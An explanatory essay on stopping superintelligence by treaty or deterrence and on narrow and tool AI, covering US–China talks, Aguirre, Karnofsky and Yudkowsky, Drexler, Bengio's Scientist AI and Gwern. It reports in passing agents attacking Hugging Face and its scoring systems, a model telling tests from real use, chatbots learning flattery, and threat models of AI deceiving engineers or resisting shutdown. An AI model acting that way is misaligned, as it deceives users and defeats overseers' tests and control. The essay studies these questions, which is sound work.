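Under MIRI's draft, members would deny AI chips to countries that didn't join. If a country tried to build superintelligence, they would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use other means to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues say that a country outside the treaty building superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, and that other countries must treat it that way. In practice, this could mean sabotage or military attack.

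Force might work against a small country, but using it against a nuclear power could start the kind of war the treaty is supposed to help prevent. The draft includes a process for settling disputes before anyone uses force. Inspections also help, because a government that discovers cheating early has more time to try sanctions. But no treaty can make it safe to attack China or the United States, so an agreement between them has to serve both countries' interests.

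The treaty would also give its two leaders a lot of power over everyone else. Either could refuse to let a developer in India or Brazil train a medium-sized model, perhaps more for commercial reasons than for safety. Governments could also use the lists of researchers and the control over chips to suppress opponents.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is a bigger threat to freedom. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. That's a good reason to prefer the treaty to an unrestricted race, but it doesn't make the treaty's own powers safe. As safeguards, Scher and colleagues suggest narrow authority, transparency and control by several countries. Plan A avoids a single global regulator and spreads AI among many companies, which seems better on this point, but it still depends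 heavily on two governments cooperating every day for a decade.

### If the agreement collapses

The AI Futures Project also considered a complete, indefinite halt, which it calls Plan S. Its main worry is that the agreement would eventually collapse and restart the race, perhaps when relations between the two countries were worse. *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which collapsed after thirty years. A longer halt also gives secret projects more time. The project still takes Plan S seriously, and one member said it might be better than Plan A.

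A collapse could also cause the hardware overhang that critics of a pause fear. Kokotajlo thinks countries could by then have 10 or even 100 times as much compute as when the deal began. Under Plan A, countries would therefore destroy the data centres they had built since the agreement. To allow this, each side would put its newest computers where the other could reach them.

This might discourage cheating, since a country that broke the deal would lose its best computers. It could also make a crisis more dangerous, because each side might want to destroy the other's computers first if it thought the other was about to leave the deal.

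Governments could reduce the danger further by dismantling the chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues say it might then take a country a decade or more to build new ones, giving others plenty of time to intervene. They decided against this because it would stop people from using today's AI and make the treaty harder for governments to accept. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred a middle course where algorithms continue to improve but governments heavily restrict the supply of compute, and thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

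### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes restraining a race through deterrence instead. It argues that states can stop a rival from trying to dominate the world with AI if they threaten to sabotage its projects. A state could start by spying on the projects, then secretly interfere with training, and then attack data centres or their power supplies. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

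This has the advantage that nobody needs to sign anything or trust anyone. The threat is also plausible, because AI projects are hard to protect. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that the American supply chain for AI is "highly exposed to adversary espionage and denial operations". The United States depends on Chinese manufacturers for important data centre components, many of which China could tamper with.

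Deterrence works best when both sides know what will trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a state may not know whether its rival's next model is a slightly better chatbot or the start of rapid self-improvement. It might therefore attack too late, or start a war over a harmless project. Sabotage also leaves the rival's researchers and ideas intact, so the project could resume at a better-protected site.

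The threat might stop one country from making a sudden dash for superintelligence, but it wouldn't necessarily stop several countries from approaching it together without knowing how to control it. It is more useful as a backup for an agreement than as a substitute. Scher and colleagues note that chips kept in known places are easier to monitor and disable, so a treaty could also make the threat clearer and more credible.

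### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials have discussed the dangers of AI since 2023, but their agreements so far don't limit its development. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a meeting in Switzerland in 2024 at which the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to American limits on chip sales. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. In November 2024, however, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

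The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing these talks, but changed its mind in spring 2026 after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But the Chinese government's announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still used "AI".

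The incident channel could be useful after something like the attack on Hugging Face. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that a government might use it when an AI agent breaks into websites in the other country. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report such incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to share. This is much easier than agreeing to a halt, but a stronger treaty would require the same kind of reporting.

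Before the two presidents met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent announced an agreement that people should always take part in major military decisions involving AI.

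Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in control of military AI is vague. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry said AI should stay under human control but didn't mention specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

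### How far governments are from a treaty

In Shenzhen, Trump said that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management, but that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's statement in July that AI shouldn't be "a solo performance by a single country". Xi was calling for open-source AI and help for developing countries, not for a slowdown, although his words sound more favourable to a treaty than Trump's.

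The two countries also continue to compete. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its limits on China's access to chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead because he sees it as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December.

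Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt an AI safety "pact" in Manchester next November, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek report of a Politico article. He would need the support of both the United States and China, and few people know what the pact would contain.

A treaty would also have to settle who keeps the lead, a disagreement that better inspections can't resolve. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A appeals to China because it would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but that these are the terms Washington is least likely to accept. If the agreement instead preserved a large American lead, China would see it as an attempt to hold China back.

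Kokotajlo replies that superintelligence threatens the country that owns it far more than nuclear weapons do. It might turn on its makers, or a president might use it to end American democracy. A government that believed this could reasonably give up some of its lead. Similarly, states in Roussel and colleagues' model can do better by pausing when their fear of losing control is strong enough. Trump's statements suggest that he doesn't yet believe superintelligence is so dangerous to its owner.

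Voters seem more cautious. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. A combined 64% wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI, either "until it is proven safe and controllable" or ever. Only 5% preferred fast, unregulated development. But neither this question nor the poll on AI safety rules that Wiblin cites covered sharing American research with China or letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres. The polls show support for caution, but they are weak evidence that voters would accept either treaty.

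Some politicians want to go further. After Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November about handing society over to AI, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. That would also slow China somewhat and give American negotiators a working system to show the Chinese government.

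## What narrow AI means and why it might be safer

Proposals to stop superintelligence usually would still allow other kinds of AI. MIRI's draft treaty, for instance, would allow exceptions for self-driving cars and medical technology. Supporters often call the permitted systems "narrow" or "tools", but they use these words for three different limits: the system works in only one domain, it doesn't act on its own, or it isn't very capable. Each limit reduces different dangers, and a system with one may lack the other two.

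### Three kinds of limit

A program that reads chest X-rays works in one domain, but it might read them better than any doctor. A hospital could also let it send patients home without asking a doctor. A chatbot that only answers questions has little autonomy but covers nearly every subject. A small model on a phone may chat about anything and even book appointments, but it is too weak to do much harm.

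Strictly speaking, only the X-ray program is narrow AI. "Tool AI" is a broader term for AI meant to stay a controllable instrument because it lacks full autonomy, full generality or superhuman capability.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes narrowness in terms of what people can predict. People can't predict a top chess program's moves, or they could beat it, but they know it will only play chess. They can't fully predict even what kinds of things a general-purpose AI will do. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text accurately, and the model developed many abilities that its trainers hadn't predicted or intended.

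Giving a general-purpose system a narrow job doesn't make it narrow AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were supposed to solve cybersecurity problems, but they ran on general-purpose models with enough knowledge of scoring systems and computer networks to attack both. Similarly, a railway might instruct its chatbot to discuss only tickets, but the underlying model still has extensive knowledge of chemistry.

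### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, rates AI systems on three properties. Autonomy is how independently a system acts, generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do, and intelligence is how well it does them. He thinks the great danger lies in systems that are high in all three, and suggests reading AGI as "autonomous general intelligence". In early 2025 he thought only humans had that combination.

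In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he gives three examples of the least worrying systems: a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go. Each is strong in at most one property. He also lists AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as narrow AI. The same scheme applies, at least roughly, to newer systems.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
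|---|---|---|---|
| Auction bidding program | High | Low | Low |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| AlphaGo | Low | Low | Above any human at Go |
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | Very high at one task |
| Coding agent in late 2026 | High | Fairly high | High at programming, uneven elsewhere |
| Superintelligent agent | High | High | Far above any human |

Aguirre counted advanced coding assistants as tools in early 2025, when they mostly suggested code for a person to check. Coding agents can now finish work that would take a skilled person many hours, and the models behind them can often also draft contracts or break into networks. This puts them much closer to the dangerous combination, although they are still poor at some open-ended work.

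Systems with two of the properties are more useful than systems with one, but Aguirre thinks they will take major effort to manage. An autonomous weapon could be narrow and extremely good at killing. An adviser that knew more than any expert but never acted on its own could plan a coup for its user to carry out.

The properties also affect one another. If an AI gets each step of a 20-step task right 97% of the time, it will finish the whole task only about half the time, so its owner has to watch it. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 98% of the time, and watching it will seem like a waste of money. Aguirre says general AI had remained tool-like largely because it wasn't competent enough for people to trust it with complex actions. Better models remove that obstacle, so keeping them from acting alone requires a deliberate choice.

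### What each limit protects against

The best safety argument for narrow AI is that it lacks the knowledge to plan against its operators. AlphaGo has a goal in the sense that it keeps finding new ways to win, but it models only a board with 361 points. It can't plan to deceive its engineers or stop them from switching it off, because it has no information about engineers or off switches. This would be true even if its developers had given it a bad goal. The argument is weaker for a system that predicts which adverts people will click, because it learns about people and how to influence them.

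It's also easier to test a system with one well-defined task. Biologists can compare AlphaFold's predictions with protein shapes they have measured in the laboratory. If a system passes all of 3,000 independent tests, testers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about one case in 1,000. But the tests have to resemble the system's real work, and the system has to behave the same way outside them. GPT-6 Astra could often tell a test from ordinary use, which AlphaFold can't do. And nobody has a set of correct answers for a job like running a company. Narrow systems can still fail in unusual cases, as Aguirre acknowledges, and attackers may deliberately find those cases.

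When an AI lacks autonomy, a person decides whether its plans are carried out. This helps most if the AI also has no goals of its own, because it then has nothing to gain by avoiding shutdown. An AI without tools can still have goals, though, and one that could only send messages might try to persuade someone to act for it.

A limit on capability works more simply, because a weak system can't overpower anyone or teach an amateur to make a weapon. But the limit has to be low enough to prevent this, and Anthropic already treats several of its 2026 models as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons.

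Advocates also argue that the failures of narrow systems stay local. If AlphaFold gets a protein's structure wrong, a laboratory may waste a few months. But a local failure can still be expensive. In August 2012 a faulty trading program cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. And failures would not stay local if every hospital used the same X-ray program, because all the hospitals would miss the same tumours.

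| Limit | Misuse | Seizure of power by people | Takeover by misaligned AI | Gradual handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in one domain | Helps only if the domain is harmless | Helps little, because narrow surveillance programs are enough to watch a population | Helps a lot | Helps little, because a bank can leave its lending to a narrow program |
| Doesn't act alone | Helps little, because a person can carry out the plan | Helps, because a ruler still needs people to act | Helps if people can judge the advice | Helps only while people sometimes reject the advice |
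| Less capable than experts | Helps a lot | Helps somewhat, but cheap and mediocre AI could still replace many guards | Helps while the limit holds | Helps little, because people also delegate to cheap and mediocre systems |

The case for narrow AI is much stronger for preventing an AI takeover than for preventing a gradual handover of control or a dictatorship. Narrow AI doesn't end the danger of war either. A program that only found submarines would be narrow, but it could make a nuclear power fear that it was about to lose its ability to retaliate.

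### The tool AI debate of 2012

Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky had a well-known argument about the idea of limiting only an AI's autonomy. Karnofsky was helping to run GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, when he explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) why he wouldn't recommend Yudkowsky's institute, now called MIRI. One of his objections was that the institute planned for AI that acts on its own and ignored the possibility of AI that doesn't.

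Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can ask for another. Tricking the driver would serve no purpose. As Karnofsky uses the terms, an agent calculates which action would best achieve some aim and then carries it out, while a tool does the same calculation but shows people the result, along with the likely consequences and some alternatives. Programmers can build the calculation without the action if the two can be separated.

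Karnofsky's tool could be general and far more intelligent than any person. It would work from a fixed set of data, and if it needed more, it would explain what to collect and let its users decide whether to collect it. He thought this was much safer than building an agent with carefully chosen goals. He put the chance of disaster from such an agent above 90%, even if 100 of the world's cleverest experts had checked its goals, because nobody could test the plan first.

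Yudkowsky agreed in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) that tool AI might be the right design, but he thought it was much harder than it sounded, partly because people often can't check an AI's answer. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, biologists may be unable to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. Similarly, a chess computer's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, which is too many for a person to review.

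The obvious fix, requiring explanations that people understand, can go wrong because the AI then has to choose its words by predicting their effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

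Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that software naturally takes the form of a tool. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's input, and trading programs buy and sell far too quickly for anyone to approve each order. People design systems to run without human input when that input would be too slow or add too little.

Both men were partly right. The first popular chatbots were remarkably general and mostly answered questions, which is closer to what Karnofsky expected. Companies then trained similar models to use tools and finish long tasks, for the reasons Yudkowsky gave. His worry about explanations was also well founded. Many chatbots learned to flatter their users because developers rewarded answers that people liked, so even a system that only talks can learn to steer people.

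Karnofsky answered the objection that competing teams would build agents anyway to gain power. He argued that teams that reckless would also ignore any theory of how to give agents good goals, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That is a good reply to Yudkowsky's institute, but it means tool AI needs enforcement as well as good design.

### Drexler's services

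In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could get the benefits of superintelligence from a large collection of AI services, without a single general agent. Each service would do a bounded task with limited time and resources. For example, an engineer planning a bridge might use one service to survey the ground, another to draft designs and a third to check the loads. The engineer would then choose a design.

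The collection could grow until it covered nearly everything people wanted, including the design of new services. AI would then speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself. Aguirre similarly proposes combining AI and ordinary software into systems that people can monitor. Only the whole system would be both general and highly capable, and no component would be close to AGI.

The safety of this arrangement depends on how people connect the services. If someone writes a program that sends a planning service's advice to a payment service, reports the result back and requests the next step, they have built an agent out of parts that aren't agents. Limited budgets and separate checks would still make it easier to control than one large system. But the checks could all fail together if every service used the same underlying model, and companies now build many of their products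 on a single model. Drexler's arrangement also does little to slow a race, since the services could make AI research very fast.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI" is the most developed proposal for a capable AI that has no goals. According to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025, agency depends on what a system is able to do, how far it pursues goals, and how intelligent it is. LawZero wants to keep increasing intelligence while limiting the other two, so Scientist AI is not narrow. Bengio described it to 80,000 Hours as a way to build safe superintelligence, which makes it as much an alternative to narrow AI as an example of tool AI.

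Its central component is a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains two ways the predictor's training would differ from a chatbot's.

The first concerns the data. A chatbot trained on the sentence "I don't want to be switched off" learns to write similar sentences. The predictor's data would instead record that a particular person wrote this sentence on a particular date, and the predictor would look for the best explanation of why. It would treat the claim itself as something that might be true or false. Developers could then ask it what is true instead of what a person would say.

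Training would also never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. It would learn from a fixed set of data, and developers couldn't choose between two versions by seeing which did better after release. This would remove the incentive to flatter people. Separate code that people can audit would handle any actions, such as searching the web. Before releasing an answer, that code would use the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the chance of harm, and withhold the answer if the increase was too large.

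Bengio and colleagues then prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that score equally well in training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C were 100 million, the limit would be 10%.

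They expect R to be tiny because a serious disaster would take many false reassurances that all fit together, and they expect C to be small because training never rewards such a pattern. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured R or C. The method also needs a reliable way to convert ordinary text into the new kind of data. The paper sets requirements for this but doesn't provide a finished algorithm, and it doesn't fully solve the problem that a model might hold beliefs it can't put into words.

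Even an honest predictor would influence the world. If it predicted that a bank was about to fail, customers might withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. If it predicted that the bank would survive, they might leave their money there, and that prediction would come true too. Bengio and colleagues would have the separate code choose between such answers by explicit, audited criteria. That makes the choice visible, but somebody still has to decide the criteria.

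*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as agents, and that Bengio hasn't thought through what would happen if it succeeded. The second objection is hard to dismiss, because LawZero says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that its safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. A terrorist could use a very good predictor to find out which of ten plans was most likely to work. Anyone could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying it out.

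LawZero is well funded but has few results so far. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* (2026) says LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic donors and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Nvidia donated computing power in July 2026, according to LawZero. In September, Canada and Germany gave it C$300 million (about US$216 million), according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* says the money will help pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computers in Canada. LawZero had roughly 40 employees when its co-president told The Logic that he could see it growing to 100 within a year.

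LawZero's first product will probably be a guardrail that monitors agents such as Claude and blocks actions it rates as too risky. Bengio told CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that LawZero has moved to shorter-term goals because he now expects things to go wrong sooner. LawZero wants to show that a different kind of training can produce AI that doesn't cheat. A good guardrail would make today's agents safer, but it might also make companies more willing to use them.

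### Chainsaws and tigers

Aguirre warns that being a tool doesn't make something inherently safe, only not inherently unsafe. He compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. The chainsaw has no plans of its own, but it can still kill its user or someone the user wants to hurt.

People can misuse narrow AI to design chemical weapons even when it has no goals of its own and does exactly what its users ask. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that they had reversed the scoring in a narrow program that designs medicines, so that it favoured poisonous molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and making and spreading a chemical weapon is much harder than designing one.

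Aguirre also expects more ordinary harms, such as convincing scams, lost jobs and entertainment that AI tailors to addict a particular person. He would restrict the public release of powerful tools, because people who can modify a model can usually remove its safeguards. To keep these restrictions from concentrating power, he suggests public or nonprofit AI developers, and assistants with a legal duty to put their users first.

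He thinks people can probably manage such tools, at least while they stay about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. The best systems of late 2026 are far more capable, so his conclusion doesn't automatically apply to them.

Aguirre wants tools that act on their own to come with guarantees like those engineers give for other dangerous machines, with a probability of failure and a good reason to believe it. Mathematicians can already prove simple facts about short programs, such as that a person can always shut them down, and he hopes AI will help extend such proofs to much larger systems. Such a proof would help against an AI that resisted its owner, but not against an owner who used the AI to do harm.

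## Whether narrow AI can deliver, and whether the line can be held

If tools could supply nearly everything people hope to get from AGI, people would lose very little by giving it up. *Keep the Future Human* claims that tools could supply "(almost) everything". Aguirre argues that biologists and chemists would gain enormously from better tools, so nobody needs "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses". He admits that some cures would take longer, which he considers a real drawback. He thinks almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits of AGI if people waited until they could build it safely, but roughly 600 million people would die during a ten-year wait and miss those benefits.

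The tools in Aguirre's claim include narrow AI, general systems that only answer questions, and general systems that are no better than people. The evidence for narrow AI is therefore only part of the evidence for his claim.

### What specialised systems have done

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is still the best-known success of narrow AI. In a 2020 contest its median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. By 2022, biologists had spent half a century working out roughly 190,000 structures. That year DeepMind published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold took about a 100,000th as much compute as GPT-4.

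Its successors predict more than a protein's shape. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and drug molecules. Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released in June 2025, estimates how tightly a drug molecule will bind to its target. Its developers reported that it came close to the accuracy of the best physics simulations and ran at least 1,000 times faster.

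In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one. The centre said the AI was up to 20% better on many measures, including the tracks of tropical storms, and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. But the older system is still needed, because the AI works on a coarser grid and was trained on reconstructions of past weather that were made partly with physics models.

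DeepMind's AlphaGenome reads up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how a mutation will affect the activity of nearby genes. In tests DeepMind published in June 2025, it matched or beat the best rival models on 24 of 26 benchmarks for predicting the effects of mutations. The model helps researchers choose which mutations to study, though they still have to confirm its predictions in a laboratory.

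Turning better predictions into medicines still requires large trials, which take years however the drug was designed. The company Insilico Medicine used specialised AI to choose a target and design a drug, rentosertib, for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a trial published in June 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 ml more air on average after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 ml less. This is promising, but the trial had only 71 patients in four groups and mainly tested safety.

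All these fields have large amounts of uniform data and a clear way to score predictions. Forecasters, for example, can check their predictions for the next day against what happened. But there is no comparable database of well-run hospitals from which AI could learn to run another.

### What general models did in 2026

General models have had their most impressive successes in mathematics, but people have checked some of the results much more thoroughly than others. In August an early version of GPT-6 Astra solved ten research problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding the solutions at about $2,000, and the company supplied a proof of each in the proof-checking language Lean. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit.

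International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 math problems and released 722 of the resulting manuscripts in October. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some unchecked proofs could contain serious errors.

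A proof can also pass a machine check without matching the paper that describes it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for how fluids flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the machine-checked Lean code doesn't match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result.

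OpenAI's model also produced a claimed proof for half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether an important theory in physics is mathematically sound and whether it rules out massless particles. Five physicists recruited by OpenAI accepted the proof of soundness in November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* adds that the physicists don't claim to fully understand the proof, and that it doesn't help answer the question about particles.

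Four checks of the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis covered all 175,187 files and found no errors, according to the mathematician Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One of them used a second, independently written proof checker. Rubinstein is also trying to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language, but his 265-page draft still depends on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps that Alpöge admits he doesn't fully understand, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026).

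General models have also written large programs. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 Claude agents to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 of computing, they had a compiler of about 100,000 lines that could build the core of the Linux operating system. Carlini reported that it relied on an existing compiler for some steps and that the code it produced ran slowly.

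The best-publicised result in biology is much less certain. In September Anthropic said that 950 Claude agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. The company says this analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months. The pattern resembles part of the system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR. But Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that nobody yet knows what the newly found sequences do, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work.

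Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist in Copenhagen, says his team had already found the same pattern and had shared unpublished findings with Claude while using it for research. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Mestre's work influenced the result. Even if Claude found the pattern independently, that pattern is only a lead, whereas laboratories already use AlphaFold's predictions daily.

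### Which benefits need a general system

Mathematics allows a fairly direct comparison of specialised and general systems, because the specialised ones were ahead until recently. In 2024 DeepMind tested two of them, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The two systems scored 28 out of 42, enough for a silver medal, but people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, general models from OpenAI and DeepMind scored 35, enough for gold. They read the problems in ordinary English and finished within the contest's time limit.

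In July 2025 a contributor to the Lean community's forum explained that research groups had also changed their methods. They used to train search programs on masses of formal problems, much as DeepMind had trained AlphaZero to play Go, but were now training language models to write Lean. A model trained on a wide range of text can also apply an idea from a distant branch of mathematics, which often matters more in research than in a contest.

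However, people trust these results largely because of a narrow program. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes Lean's core as a small piece of conventional code that applies fixed rules of logic. Programmers have written several versions of it, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Someone still has to confirm that the code being checked states the right problem. Doctors have no comparable way to check whether a new cancer drug will work.

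Specialised systems are still the obvious choice for forecasting weather and predicting protein structure. A general agent that needed a protein's shape would probably run AlphaFold, as a biologist would.

Many other benefits need generality but little autonomy. A good tutor has to notice that a pupil's mistake in physics comes from a gap in algebra, but doesn't have to act without the pupil. The same is true of an assistant that explains a diagnosis. Writing a large program or running a research project benefits from both generality and autonomy, because most of the time people save comes from not having to approve every step. If the goal is to automate most work, tools by definition can't fully achieve it.

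Aguirre could fairly reply that people have barely used the AI they already have. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth. Writing in Mint, a former governor of India's central bank finds that most mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly, and complains that AI may solve a version of the Navier–Stokes problem while his bank still lacks a chatbot that can reliably sort out a funds transfer. But both men have general models in mind, so this is a much better argument for stopping at today's level of AI than for using only narrow AI.

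The claim that narrow AI can deliver "almost everything" is therefore too strong. It is more plausible for tools in Aguirre's wider sense, at least for people willing to wait longer for new medicines.

### Why tools turn into agents

Even if AI tools could deliver most of the benefits, companies might turn them into agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools because they are more useful to customers and because taking actions makes AI more intelligent.

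The first argument, which Yudkowsky also made in 2012, is that people slow systems down. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, even infinitely fast software can only double its speed. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Customers also want the whole job done, just as someone who asks for directions wants to reach the destination.

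The second argument is that an AI learns faster if it can choose what to do next. Suppose a cable has 1,000 sections and one is broken. An AI that chooses each test after seeing the last result can check the middle, then the middle of the remaining half, and find the break in ten tests. If it had to choose every test in advance, it might need 999. Gwern adds that an agent can always limit itself to answering questions, so with enough training it should never do worse than a tool.

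*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that training AI to be more effective also tends to make it more agent-like. *Tools want to become agents* describes another way AI could become an agent. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the best plan may be to let the AI pursue the goal itself.

General models have a commercial advantage too, because a company can sell one model for thousands of jobs, and skills learned in one field may help in another. How far skills transfer is uncertain. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that skill at proving theorems may not carry far beyond mathematics and programming, so AI might solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, specialised products would keep more of the market.

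Gwern's argument about speed applies much better to some fields than to others. A new drug takes around ten years to reach patients. If people spend ten weeks of that time reviewing an AI's suggestions, removing that review would save only about 2% of the time. The gain is far larger in trading, hacking, war and AI research, where steps follow one another quickly. So keeping people involved may slow medicine only slightly, but it would be hard to enforce in the fields where agents worry people most.

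Autonomy also comes in degrees. A trading program acts without waiting for approval, but only within limits its owner has set. Many of Gwern's examples of useful "actions" are even more limited, such as choosing which part of a picture to examine or which data to learn from, and an AI can do these without gaining any power over the outside world. But training an AI only to predict a fixed set of data doesn't reliably keep it a tool. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, could imitate agents.

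The argument from competition gives good reason to expect voluntary restraint to fail. It's a weaker objection to a law that binds every competitor, since nobody would lose customers by obeying it, but such a law has to define what it forbids.

### Where narrow AI ends

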